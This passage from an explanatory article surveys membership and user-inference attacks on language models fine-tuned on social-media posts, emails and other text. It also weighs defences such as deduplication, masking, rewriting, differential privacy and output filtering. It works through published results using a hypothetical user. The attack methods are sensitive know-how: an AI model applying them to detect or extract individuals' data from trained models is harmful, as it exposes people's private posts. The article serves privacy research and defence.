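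A simplified case shows what the gap depends on. Suppose that one in ten of Mara's posts is "chemo brain again", compared with one in a thousand of everyone else's, and that the fine-tuned model learns the overall frequency perfectly. If Mara wrote 1% of the training posts, the phrase's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.00199, which adds 0.69 to its score. If she wrote 0.04%, the probability rises only to 0.00104, which adds 0.04. Kandpal and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a model that has learned its training mix perfectly and a reference that has learned everything except Mara's share, her expected score is at most

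$$\bar T \le \alpha\,\chi^2(D_{\text{Mara}} \,\Vert\, D_{\text{others}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is her share of the data and $\chi^2$ measures how much her writing differs from everyone else's. People who write a lot, or write unusually, are therefore the easiest to detect.

### Results on Reddit, news and email

For the main tests, Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters on texts from half the users in each collection. They set aside a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker and never trained on those. In the news collection, each "user" is a website.

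| Collection | Users | AUROC | Contributors found at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 56% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| News articles | 2,839 | 66% | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Enron emails | 136 | 88% | 4.4% | 27.9% |

On Reddit, the attack was barely better than guessing. On the Enron emails it did much better, as the bound predicts. Only 68 people wrote that model's training text, so each contributed about 1.5% on average, compared with 0.04% for a Reddit user. Emails also contain names and signatures. But the detection rates are imprecise with so few people, since the 4.4% corresponds to only three of them.

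The Reddit score also comes from unusually long comments. According to the 2023 version, the researchers removed every comment shorter than 250 tokens and kept only people who had at least 100 comments left. The attacker typically had a dozen or more of these long comments per person. Fifteen-token posts like Mara's would each give the attacker far less evidence, so the average Reddit user who writes short comments may be even harder to detect.

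Repeating a phrase across posts can make a person easier to detect in training data. In one experiment, researchers took real Reddit users, copied a ten-token phrase from one of each user's comments and inserted it into all of that user's other comments. This raised the detection AUROC from 56% to 65%. The repetition was artificial, but someone who ends every post with the same slogan would produce a similar pattern.

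The attack worked better with more texts, though one was often enough for a weak signal. The AUROC was 62% with one document per news site and 68% with 50. With a single email, it was 73%. The attacker did best when she had the exact model the developer had started from. Using GPT-2 as the reference instead lowered the AUROC on Enron from 88% to 74% but made almost no difference for news.

A model with ten times as many parameters was no easier to attack on the news collection, with an AUROC of 65%. Verbatim memorisation, by contrast, usually increases with model size. The larger model predicted everyone's text better, but the gap between contributors and others stayed almost the same. This comparison covers only two small models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

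The researchers also found that GPT-Neo's pretraining data included some text from all three collections. They argue that this made the attack harder, because the original model had probably been trained on text by the people in both groups.

### Why the two Reddit results differ

Song and Shmatikov reached an AUROC of about 90% with 4,000 Reddit users, while Kandpal and colleagues reached 56% with about 2,600 contributors. The most important difference is probably that Song and Shmatikov tested the comments the model had trained on, so their audit could detect memorised rare words in their original context. Kandpal and colleagues tested new comments, where only a person's writing habits could show that her posts had been used in training.

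The models also differed. The earlier one was a small recurrent network trained only on text from the Reddit users in the experiment. GPT-Neo had already learned how people write on Reddit, so it had less to learn from each contributor.

Each user's share of the data explains the trend within each study. Song and Shmatikov's results got worse as they added users, and Kandpal and colleagues' AUROC rose from 56% to 60% when they used a smaller Reddit collection with 2,774 users. User share does not explain the gap between the studies, because the average user's share was slightly larger in Kandpal and colleagues' later study.

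Song and Shmatikov used real Reddit accounts and divided text at random only for their substitute data, such as the Wikipedia text. But Kandpal and colleagues describe the "users" in this earlier study as random subsets of the data, which would make the comparison meaningless.

### Defences tested against user inference

Kandpal and colleagues tested several measures that a developer might already use for other reasons. One of these, clipping the gradients without adding noise, had no effect on detection. Artificial users whose text contained a repeated phrase were easy to detect, but their gradients were no larger than other users', so clipping did not affect them more than others.

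Stopping the training early also seemed to help little, because the attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the fine-tuning on news and 18% on Reddit. But guessing would score an AUROC of 50%, and 95% of the final AUROC on Reddit is about 53%, so roughly half of the attack's small advantage over guessing developed after that point. Early stopping may therefore have been more useful on Reddit than the researchers' summary suggests, although it would also have left the model less accurate.

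Limiting each user's contribution worked much better. For artificial users in the news collection, the AUROC fell from 77% with 100 documents each to almost 50% with five, and the pattern on Reddit was similar. A large platform could apply such a limit and still have enough text, but a developer with text from only a few hundred people would lose most of the training data. Removing exact duplicates within each news site lowered the AUROC from 66% to 59%.

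The researchers also trained on the Enron emails with differential privacy for each email.

| Epsilon per email | Loss on new emails | AUROC | Contributors found at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 2.43 | 88.1% | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| 32 | 2.67 | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 8 | 2.71 | 66.7% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 64.7% | 8.8% | 11.8% |

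Private training made the attack much less successful overall, but even with an epsilon of 2, the attack did much better than guessing. The privacy guarantee covers single emails, and the training data contained about 600 per person. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack detected six or seven people instead of three, but this increase could be due to chance. Private training took 24 hours instead of an hour and a half, and the resulting model was worse at predicting new emails.

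### Tweets and learner essays in NLP-PRISM

Goswami and colleagues fine-tuned three models for six classification tasks and attacked them with shadow models. They report membership inference on social media text with an AUROC of up to 81%, but the highest scores in their table come from essays by people learning English, which are not social media posts.

| Task | Training text | XLM-R | GPT-2 | FLAN-T5 |
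|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Tweets (Sentiment140) | 62% | 66% | 55% |
| Offensive language | Tweets (OLID) | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| Mixed languages | Malayalam-English comments | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Emotion | Dialogue (MELD) | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Dialect | English and Spanish texts | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Native language | Learner essays (TOEFL11) | 81% | 79% | 76% |

On tweets, the scores range from 55% to 76%. The scores for the two tweet collections may differ because of the collections' sizes. Sentiment140 contains 1.6 million tweets and OLID about 14,000, so if the researchers used the complete collections, a single tweet could have more influence in OLID. The essays are also much longer than tweets, which gives a classifier more to fit.

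Goswami and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on altered text, in which they masked names and places and introduced spelling errors. They report each model's performance with and without these changes, but only one attack score per model and task, so the results don't show whether masking made the attack harder. Masking lowered XLM-R's F1 score from 58% to 35% for identifying native languages, but only from 84% to 82% for identifying offensive tweets.

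A second attack tried to infer personal attributes, such as dialect or gender, from the models' internal vectors. Its accuracy was 50% to 61% for Sentiment140, 65% to 72% for OLID, and up to 75% for the essays. These figures are hard to interpret because the results do not include the accuracy of always guessing the most common attribute, which would be 70% if 70% of the writers belonged to one group. A correct inference would also not show that the model was trained on the person's text, because the attack can be run on anyone's text.

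### Testing a single post

Most attacks on a single text start from the model's loss, which the search for copied text in GPT-2's output also used for ranking. The difficulty is to decide whether a loss is unusually low for that text. In 2023 Mattern and colleagues proposed comparing the text with slightly altered versions, called neighbours, and included tweets in their tests. As Kandpal and colleagues point out, this removes the need to know what the training data looked like. With $n$ neighbours $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_n$, the score is

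$$s(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde x_i).$$

Suppose Mara's post has a loss of 2.1, and versions with another day, hospital or treatment have losses of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The score is her post's loss minus the average of the others, or −0.9, which suggests that the model has memorised her exact wording. But "good morning everyone" also has a lower loss than "good morning anyone" under a model that was not trained on the post, so the attacker must also estimate how large a difference to expect without such training.

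Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, went back to using a reference model but changed how they combine the tokens. They found that a few words often dominate the average. On a cancer forum, for example, fine-tuning would make "oncologist" much more predictable in every post, including those the developer left out. Their attack slides a window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss:

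$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\big(\ell^{\text{ref}}_j - \ell^{\text{tuned}}_j\big) > 0\right],$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on token $j$, $n$ the number of tokens and $w$ the width of the window. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The final score averages $T(w)$ over widths from 2 to 40 tokens.

The table compares two invented eight-token posts, using windows of three tokens. The numbers are the reduction in loss for each token after fine-tuning.

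| Post | Reduction in loss, token by token | Average | Windows with a positive sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 | 6 of 6 |
| Not in the training data | −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 4.0 | 0.38 | 1 of 6 |

The average favours the wrong post because of its last token. Counting windows limits that token to one vote.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on models fine-tuned for three passes over 10,000 texts. Across eleven collections, one of them from Reddit, they report an average AUROC of 84% in the introduction and 83% in the results. The best earlier attack scored 75%, and attacks without a reference model stayed near 60%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new attack found 14.6% of training texts and the best earlier one found 5.2%.

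All the texts had at least 512 tokens. A text of that length has 510 three-token windows, while Mara's post has 13, and windows wider than 15 tokens don't fit in it. The attack would therefore have much less evidence about a short post. Someone with many of her posts could average their scores, which Kandpal and colleagues note can turn any text-level score into a user-level score. The attack also needs the loss on every token, which hosted chatbots often don't provide.

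### The trouble with tests on large pretrained models

Detection results on fine-tuned models are weak evidence about the models behind commercial chatbots. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results on pretraining data to its size, the small number of passes over it and the blurred boundary between text that is in it and text that isn't. A post that the developer left out may still appear in the data as a quotation or near-copy, so a model can be trained on the post's content even when the post itself is correctly described as "not in the training data".

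Some attacks on pretrained models have high published scores. *CheckMIABench* (2026) argues that these scores come mainly from differences between the test texts labelled as training data and those labelled as outside it. The widely used benchmark WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after January 2023 as outside texts. The two groups also differ in subject and vocabulary, so an attack can separate them by date without detecting any effect of training.

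A test on posts would have the same flaw, since slang and news change even faster. Researchers can check for it by training a simple classifier on word counts, without using the language model. *CheckMIABench* cites a 2025 study in which such a classifier could tell training texts from other texts. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, such a classifier scored about 50%, roughly chance, which makes their results on fine-tuned models more credible.

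Changing the cutoff date doesn't solve the problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests an attack that needs only a model's written output. The attack gives the model the beginning of a text and measures how much of the true ending appears in the model's continuations. The paper uses both WikiMIA and a version with a later cutoff, and acknowledges that the newer version probably has the same flaw. It still uses both because few other benchmarks work for OpenAI's closed models, whose training data is unknown. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the attack could identify Mara's posts.

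Open training data makes a fairer test possible. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark based on OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. The benchmark covers pretraining and later stages of training, matches training texts with outside texts on three characteristics, and searches the training data to remove outside texts that appear in it. A second version deliberately mismatches the two groups so researchers can measure how much an attack depends on such differences.

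Mara can't search the training data of a closed model, but she can plant a canary before a company collects her posts. She could write 1,000 equally odd phrases, have a computer pick one at random, and include it in many of her posts while keeping the others private. After the model's release, she would rank all 1,000 phrases by the model's loss on each. If the company had not trained on text containing the chosen phrase, that phrase would have only a 1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. This figure depends on the random choice and on the other phrases staying private. The method does not help with posts she has already published, and a result outside the lowest ten would not prove that the company had left her posts out, because the model might not have memorised the phrase.

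## Defences and what they cost

Once a company has a user's posts, the user can look for signs of leakage but can't prevent it. The developer can alter the posts before training, limit what the model learns from them, or restrict what people can get out of the finished model.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text most readily, so keeping only one copy of each text reduces memorisation. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported in 2022 that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once, and that removing duplicates made training text much harder to extract. In the same year, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often and were no less accurate. Deduplication takes computing time but has almost no other drawbacks.

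Deduplication suits web pages better than posts. The software usually compares whole documents or looks for long shared passages, which Lee and colleagues set at 50 tokens or more. If friends quote Mara's fifteen-token post in their own comments, such a search finds nothing. In Jayaraman and colleagues' experiment with planted passwords, each copy of a password was in a different Reddit reply, so removing duplicate replies would have left all ten copies in place. A looser rule would catch more quotations, but it would also delete posts that people wrote independently, such as "happy birthday", so the model would learn less about how people write.

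Deduplication also does nothing against attacks that need only one copy, such as gradient inversion or the inversion of a stored vector.

### Masking names and handles

Masking software replaces identifying details with labels, so that Mara's post becomes "Second round of chemo at HOSPITAL on DATE USER". A model cannot memorise a handle that is not in its training data. But the software removes only the kinds of detail it is built to detect.

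Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested masking on 5,000 computer-generated medical records. They added 100 canary records, each with an invented patient and an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib", and repeated some of them up to 64 times. OpenAI's masking software removed names, addresses and phone numbers but left the drugs, which are not usually considered identifiers. They then fine-tuned two models, with 4 billion and about 20 billion parameters, and measured how strongly each predicted the drug. For heavily repeated records, the models predicted the drug about as well as they did without masking.

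Masking also leaves writing style intact. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, collected posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. They gave an authorship model eight posts from one account and tested whether it could find another eight from the same account. The right account was always among the model's top eight candidates. Random guessing would put it there 3% of the time. The posts were unmasked, so names and topics may have helped, but the model was designed to recognise writing style. It was much less successful with a single post per account.

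Masking can also remove information the developer needs. In Goswami and colleagues' tests, changes to the text, including masking, greatly reduced the performance of a native-language classifier but barely affected a classifier for offensive tweets. Ma and colleagues left masking off for Reddit because it removed useful content. For tweets, where handles and links are common, they found masking improved privacy but preserved less of the meaning.

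### Training on rewritten posts

Instead of deleting details, a developer can have a language model rewrite every post and train on the rewritten versions. How well this protects privacy depends heavily on the instructions. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a paraphrase that kept every medical fact, the example they print still contained the patient's name, the address and "Mabsartinib". When they asked the model to replace anything rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible invention, it changed all three.

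This second kind of rewriting leaked less than plain paraphrasing with every rewriting model tested, and usually produced a more capable fine-tuned model. It still reduced leakage for canaries with 64 copies. The fine-tuned models predicted new records only slightly worse than models trained on the originals, but the developer also has to pay for a large model to process every record.

The rewritten records can be wrong, however. In the printed example, the replacement for "Mabsartinib" is imatinib, a leukaemia drug, although the patient's listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. Developers also cannot tell from reading the rewrites how much capability the fine-tuned model will lose. When Zhao and colleagues had another language model score the rewrites, its privacy scores agreed well with the measured leakage (a correlation of 0.89), but its quality scores correlated negatively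 with the fine-tuned model's capability (−0.64).

Rewriting does not guarantee privacy, because it depends on the rewriting model detecting what is sensitive. An invented drug name is easier to detect than "St Anne's on Friday". If another company runs the rewriting model, that company also receives the original posts. Synthetic text can still reveal whose data went into it. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meeus and colleagues in which traces of membership remained detectable.

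Ma and colleagues designed a rewriting method to stop people from linking an account's posts. It summarises each post, writes several new versions, and selects versions across the whole account to make two sets of its posts less like each other and more like other people's posts. With 16 rewritten posts in each set, the authorship model's average reciprocal rank was 0.40, where 1 means that the right account always comes first. Two earlier rewriting methods scored 0.55 and 0.93. About 84% of the new posts kept the original sentiment.

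The remaining score of 0.40 is far above chance, so the method makes linking harder without preventing it. The Reddit test compared rewritten posts only with each other, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could match them to Mara's originals, which may still be online. Ma and colleagues add that the method works less well for very short texts full of handles and links, which describes many tweets.

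### Synthetic text with a guarantee

Differential privacy can limit what synthetic posts reveal about the real ones. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) describes two common approaches. In one, the developer fine-tunes a text generator on the real posts with differential privacy and samples new posts from it. In the other, a public model writes candidate posts, these are compared with the private posts, and the model refines the ones that resemble them. Anyone can then train on the synthetic posts without using more of the privacy budget.

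Yue and colleagues tried the first approach with GPT-2 models and Yelp reviews. According to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), classifiers trained on the private synthetic reviews were almost as accurate as those trained on non-private ones. Without differential privacy, the generator reproduced planted canaries 80% of the time. How much such a result means for Mara depends on whether the privacy budget covers one review or everything a person wrote.

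### The unit of protection

The privacy budget limits the influence of each unit of protection, which may be one post, a fixed number of tokens, or everything one person has written. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that most papers on synthetic text do not discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect single examples.

Suppose Mara has 200 posts in the training data and each has a budget of 0.1, which sounds very strict. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the basic rule for groups. If a method protects each record with a budget $\varepsilon$ and a small allowance $\delta$, it protects $k$ records together with

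$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For Mara, $\varepsilon_k$ is 200 × 0.1 = 20, so her posts could multiply the probability of a given result by up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Including them could raise a result's chance from one in a billion to nearly even. The allowance $\delta$ also grows, from $10^{-10}$ to 0.46, so even this weak guarantee could fail almost half the time.

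The rule describes the worst case, in which all 200 posts push the model in the same direction. Actual leakage may be much lower. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a budget of 8 per record. Under the rule, a canary with 64 copies had a budget of 512, yet the model predicted the invented drug poorly. But a developer can promise Mara only the guaranteed protection, not the level seen in one attack. Kandpal and colleagues' user inference attack on the Enron emails also remained well above chance when each email had a budget of only 2.

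Protecting all of a person's posts together solves this problem, but a secret can also appear in other people's posts. If 50 friends repeat the news of Mara's chemotherapy, removing her account leaves their posts in the data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* warns that user-level protection can fail to prevent such leaks. It mentions protecting each secret as an alternative, but a developer would then have to identify every post that reveals the secret.

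### Protecting everything one person wrote

Google researchers demonstrated user-level protection on Reddit posts. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, trained a next-word predictor for phone keyboards on text by 763,430 users. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose people at random, each with the same small probability.
2. Train a copy of the current model on each chosen person's text alone, and record the total change to its parameters, $\Delta_k$.
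3. Clip each change to a length of at most $S$.
4. Add up the changes, divide by the expected number of people $m$, and add random noise to every parameter.

The new parameters are

$$\theta_{r+1} = \theta_r + \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \operatorname{clip}(\Delta_k, S) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

In the main setting, $S$ is 15 and $m$ is 5,000, so one person can move the average by at most 15/5,000, or 0.003. This limit holds whether Mara's change comes from five posts or five hundred, because the program clips the whole change. The noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.003, equal to the limit.

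| Noise σ | Clipping length S | People per round | Epsilon per person | Words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | No guarantee | 17.62% |
| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

A privacy budget of 4.6 lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point but required about 60 times as much computation. The accuracy figures for the private models are estimates because, to save computation, McMahan and colleagues trained models with the same noise but only 100 people per round, which provides no useful privacy guarantee. For the strongest noise, they also trained a model with 1,250 people per round, and its accuracy was almost identical, which supports the estimates.

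With a budget of 4.6, Mara's text can still change the probability of a result by a factor of 100. With 100 million users instead of 763,430, the same training would have a budget of about 1.2, or a factor of 3, because each person would take part in a smaller share of the rounds. Small platforms have fewer people in each round, so each person has a larger share of the average and more noise is needed to hide it. In Song and Shmatikov's experiment with only 5,000 people, user-level protection defeated their audit but made the model much less accurate.

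McMahan and colleagues also used 1,600 tokens from each person, or about a hundred posts of Mara's length. Their model had a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 common words from other sources, so it could not learn a rare handle even without noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a modern model, which can produce any handle, would lose.

The protection applies to the finished model. The server adds the noise after receiving the clipped changes, so whoever runs it could still try to reconstruct Mara's posts from hers. To prevent that, the phones would also need to use secure aggregation or add noise themselves.

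### Fine-tuning larger models

*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) explains two ways to protect whole users when a developer has all the posts on its own machines. The program can draw random posts as usual and add enough noise to cover everything one person contributed. Or it can draw random people, average the gradients of each person's posts, and clip that average.

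If the program draws random posts, the developer must limit how many each person contributes. A high limit requires more noise for everyone, while a low one discards posts by active users. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, found that the median number of posts per person worked well as the limit, which was 128 for the programming forum Stack Overflow. They also proved a tighter bound for this method. At a fixed $\delta$, the budget under this bound grew roughly in proportion to the limit in many settings, whereas under the general group rule it grew exponentially.

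Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 136 million Stack Overflow examples by 342,477 people. They compared two private training methods, one that draws people for each batch and one that draws posts. At every privacy budget they tried, models trained with either method predicted new text better than the model did before fine-tuning. Drawing people worked at least as well as drawing posts on this dataset, and its advantage was largest with a strict budget and plenty of computation. The privacy budgets are less certain, because the formulas assume that the program draws each batch independently, but it shuffled the data instead, which can weaken the guarantee. Charles and colleagues warn that developers should not use such figures to describe the protection of real sensitive data.

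Chua and colleagues measured the loss of quality by fine-tuning the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on a smaller collection, the Enron emails, which they treated as the work of about 18,000 senders. The table gives the best results from sampling senders, and lower perplexity is better.

| Epsilon per sender | Perplexity on new emails |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 18.6 |
| 8 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 |
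| 1 | 33.4 |

At a privacy budget of 8, the model on average gave each correct token about two-thirds of the probability it had without privacy protection. Chua and colleagues also examined a newer method with the best theoretical guarantee, which adds less noise when most people's gradients are similar. It would have helped only if the gradients had been at least ten times closer together. Writers on a social platform are unlikely to be much more alike than the employees of one company, so the method probably wouldn't help with social-media posts either.

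Protecting single examples reduces performance less, especially for classifiers. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another. With a privacy budget of 6.7 per example, the larger of two models was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% without privacy protection. A platform that trains a classifier for abusive posts might lose similarly little accuracy, but a user with hundreds of posts in the training data would have almost no formal protection.

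### Private training from scratch

Private fine-tuning doesn't protect text that the original model has already memorised. Google therefore trained the 1-billion-parameter model in *VaultGemma* (2025) from scratch under differential privacy. Its privacy budget ($\varepsilon$) is 2, with a $\delta$ of about $10^{-10}$, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The privacy guarantee covers only one sequence at a time, and a sequence can contain several documents or part of one. Mara's 200 posts could therefore be spread over many sequences, depending on how the source stored them. The same document could also appear in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Under the basic group rule, seven copies raise the privacy budget from 2 to 14.

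Google tested the model for verbatim memorisation by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and comparing its output with the next 50. It found no exact copies and no near-copies that differed by up to 10%, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some training text. Because the test uses 100 tokens from each text, it would miss a handle or diagnosis memorised from a 15-token post.

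The model was much worse than a recent model of similar size, as the scores in per cent show.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google judged that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training data and design, rather than from privacy.

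The largest loss was in factual knowledge, and later work confirms it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1% even though it predates all the articles.

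Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes over the data. With a privacy budget of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those it saw 60 times per pass, and often made false statements instead. The dataset was tiny, so a large model with more data may need fewer repetitions. But in a large model too, noise that hides the name of Mara's hospital also hides any other fact that few texts mention.

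Perplexity does not always reflect this damage. In the fine-tuning tests, models with differential privacy often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model on the same topics but made more false claims. Chua and colleagues' perplexities may therefore understate how much differential privacy harms people who rely on a model for facts.

### Skipping some tokens during training

A less demanding method, Goldfish, leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model is never trained to predict them. Zhao and colleagues left out about one token in four. Their models remained capable but still leaked many of the invented drug names. Apertus, a model trained using the same idea, had earlier shown no verbatim memorisation of book passages.

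The length of the secret probably explains the difference. If the program skips each token with a probability of one in four, it almost always skips at least one token of a 50-token passage. But it skips none of a four-token handle such as Mara's friend's in 32% of cases ($0.75^4$). The program skips the same tokens in identical copies, so a handle with no tokens skipped in one copy has none skipped in the others. The method is therefore better at preventing a model from reproducing books than at protecting short personal details.

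### Filtering what comes out

A company can also check a model's output before the user sees it. A typical filter stores every run of, say, ten tokens from the training data in a compact lookup table. If the next token would complete a stored run, the program picks another.

Suppose the model has memorised Mara's post and begins to reproduce it. The first nine tokens, "Second round of chemo at St Anne's on", pass because they are shorter than a stored run. The filter blocks "Friday", so the model writes the next most likely token, perhaps "friday" or "Fri", and continues. The output is no longer a verbatim copy, but it still contains the treatment, the hospital and the day. A model that has memorised a text also gives high probability to slight variations of it, so blocking the exact wording often produces one of them. Ippolito and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in 2023. Zhao and colleagues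 summarise the finding by saying that training information can remain recoverable even if the model cannot reproduce the text exactly.

Shorter runs or approximate matching would catch more copies but would also block ordinary sentences. The filter can also create a new leak, because an attacker may infer that Mara's sentence is in the lookup table if the chatbot can repeat any invented sentence but not hers. The company must also update the table whenever someone deletes a post, and the filter offers no protection once the weights are public.

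### Limiting access to the model

Hiding token probabilities blocks the window-based membership attack and makes it much harder to compare two versions of a model. Even showing fewer of the most likely words gives some protection, as it did against Song and Shmatikov's audit of Reddit users.

Some attacks, such as the one Nasr and colleagues carried out on ChatGPT, need only the model's written output. An attacker can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, so a company needs to limit the number of queries. Withholding an embedding model's weights doesn't prevent vector inversion if the attacker can still submit texts to the model.

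These limits have little effect on quality, but they hinder legitimate tests. If Mara has planted a random phrase in her posts to find out whether a company trained a model on them, she needs the model's loss on that phrase, which is harder to calculate if the company hides the model's probabilities to protect its users.

### Where researchers have tested each defence

The table shows what kind of text researchers tested each defence on, including tests where the defence failed. "Social media" means Reddit posts or tweets, and "other text" includes reviews and questions. "Not relevant" means the defence does not affect that kind of attack. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far tested that defence against that attack, though others may have. The table leaves out Ma and colleagues' Reddit results because they measured whether people could link the rewritten posts, not what a model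 leaked.

| Defence | Gradient leakage | Inverting classifiers or vectors | Extraction | Comparing versions | Detecting a post or person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | — | — | Other text | — | Other text |
| Limiting texts per person | — | — | — | — | Social media |
| Masking names and handles | — | — | Other text | — | — |
| Rewritten or synthetic text | — | — | Other text | — | Other text |
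| Replacing tokens before training | Other text | — | — | — | — |
| Secure aggregation | Other text | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Skipping tokens in the loss | — | — | Other text | — | — |
| Noise in training, without user-level protection | Other text | — | Other text | — | Other text |
| User-level differential privacy | — | — | — | — | Social media |
| Noise or rounding in stored vectors | Not relevant | Other text | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
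| Output filters | Not relevant | Not relevant | Other text | — | — |
| Withholding weights or probabilities | Not relevant | Other text | Other text | Other text | Social media |
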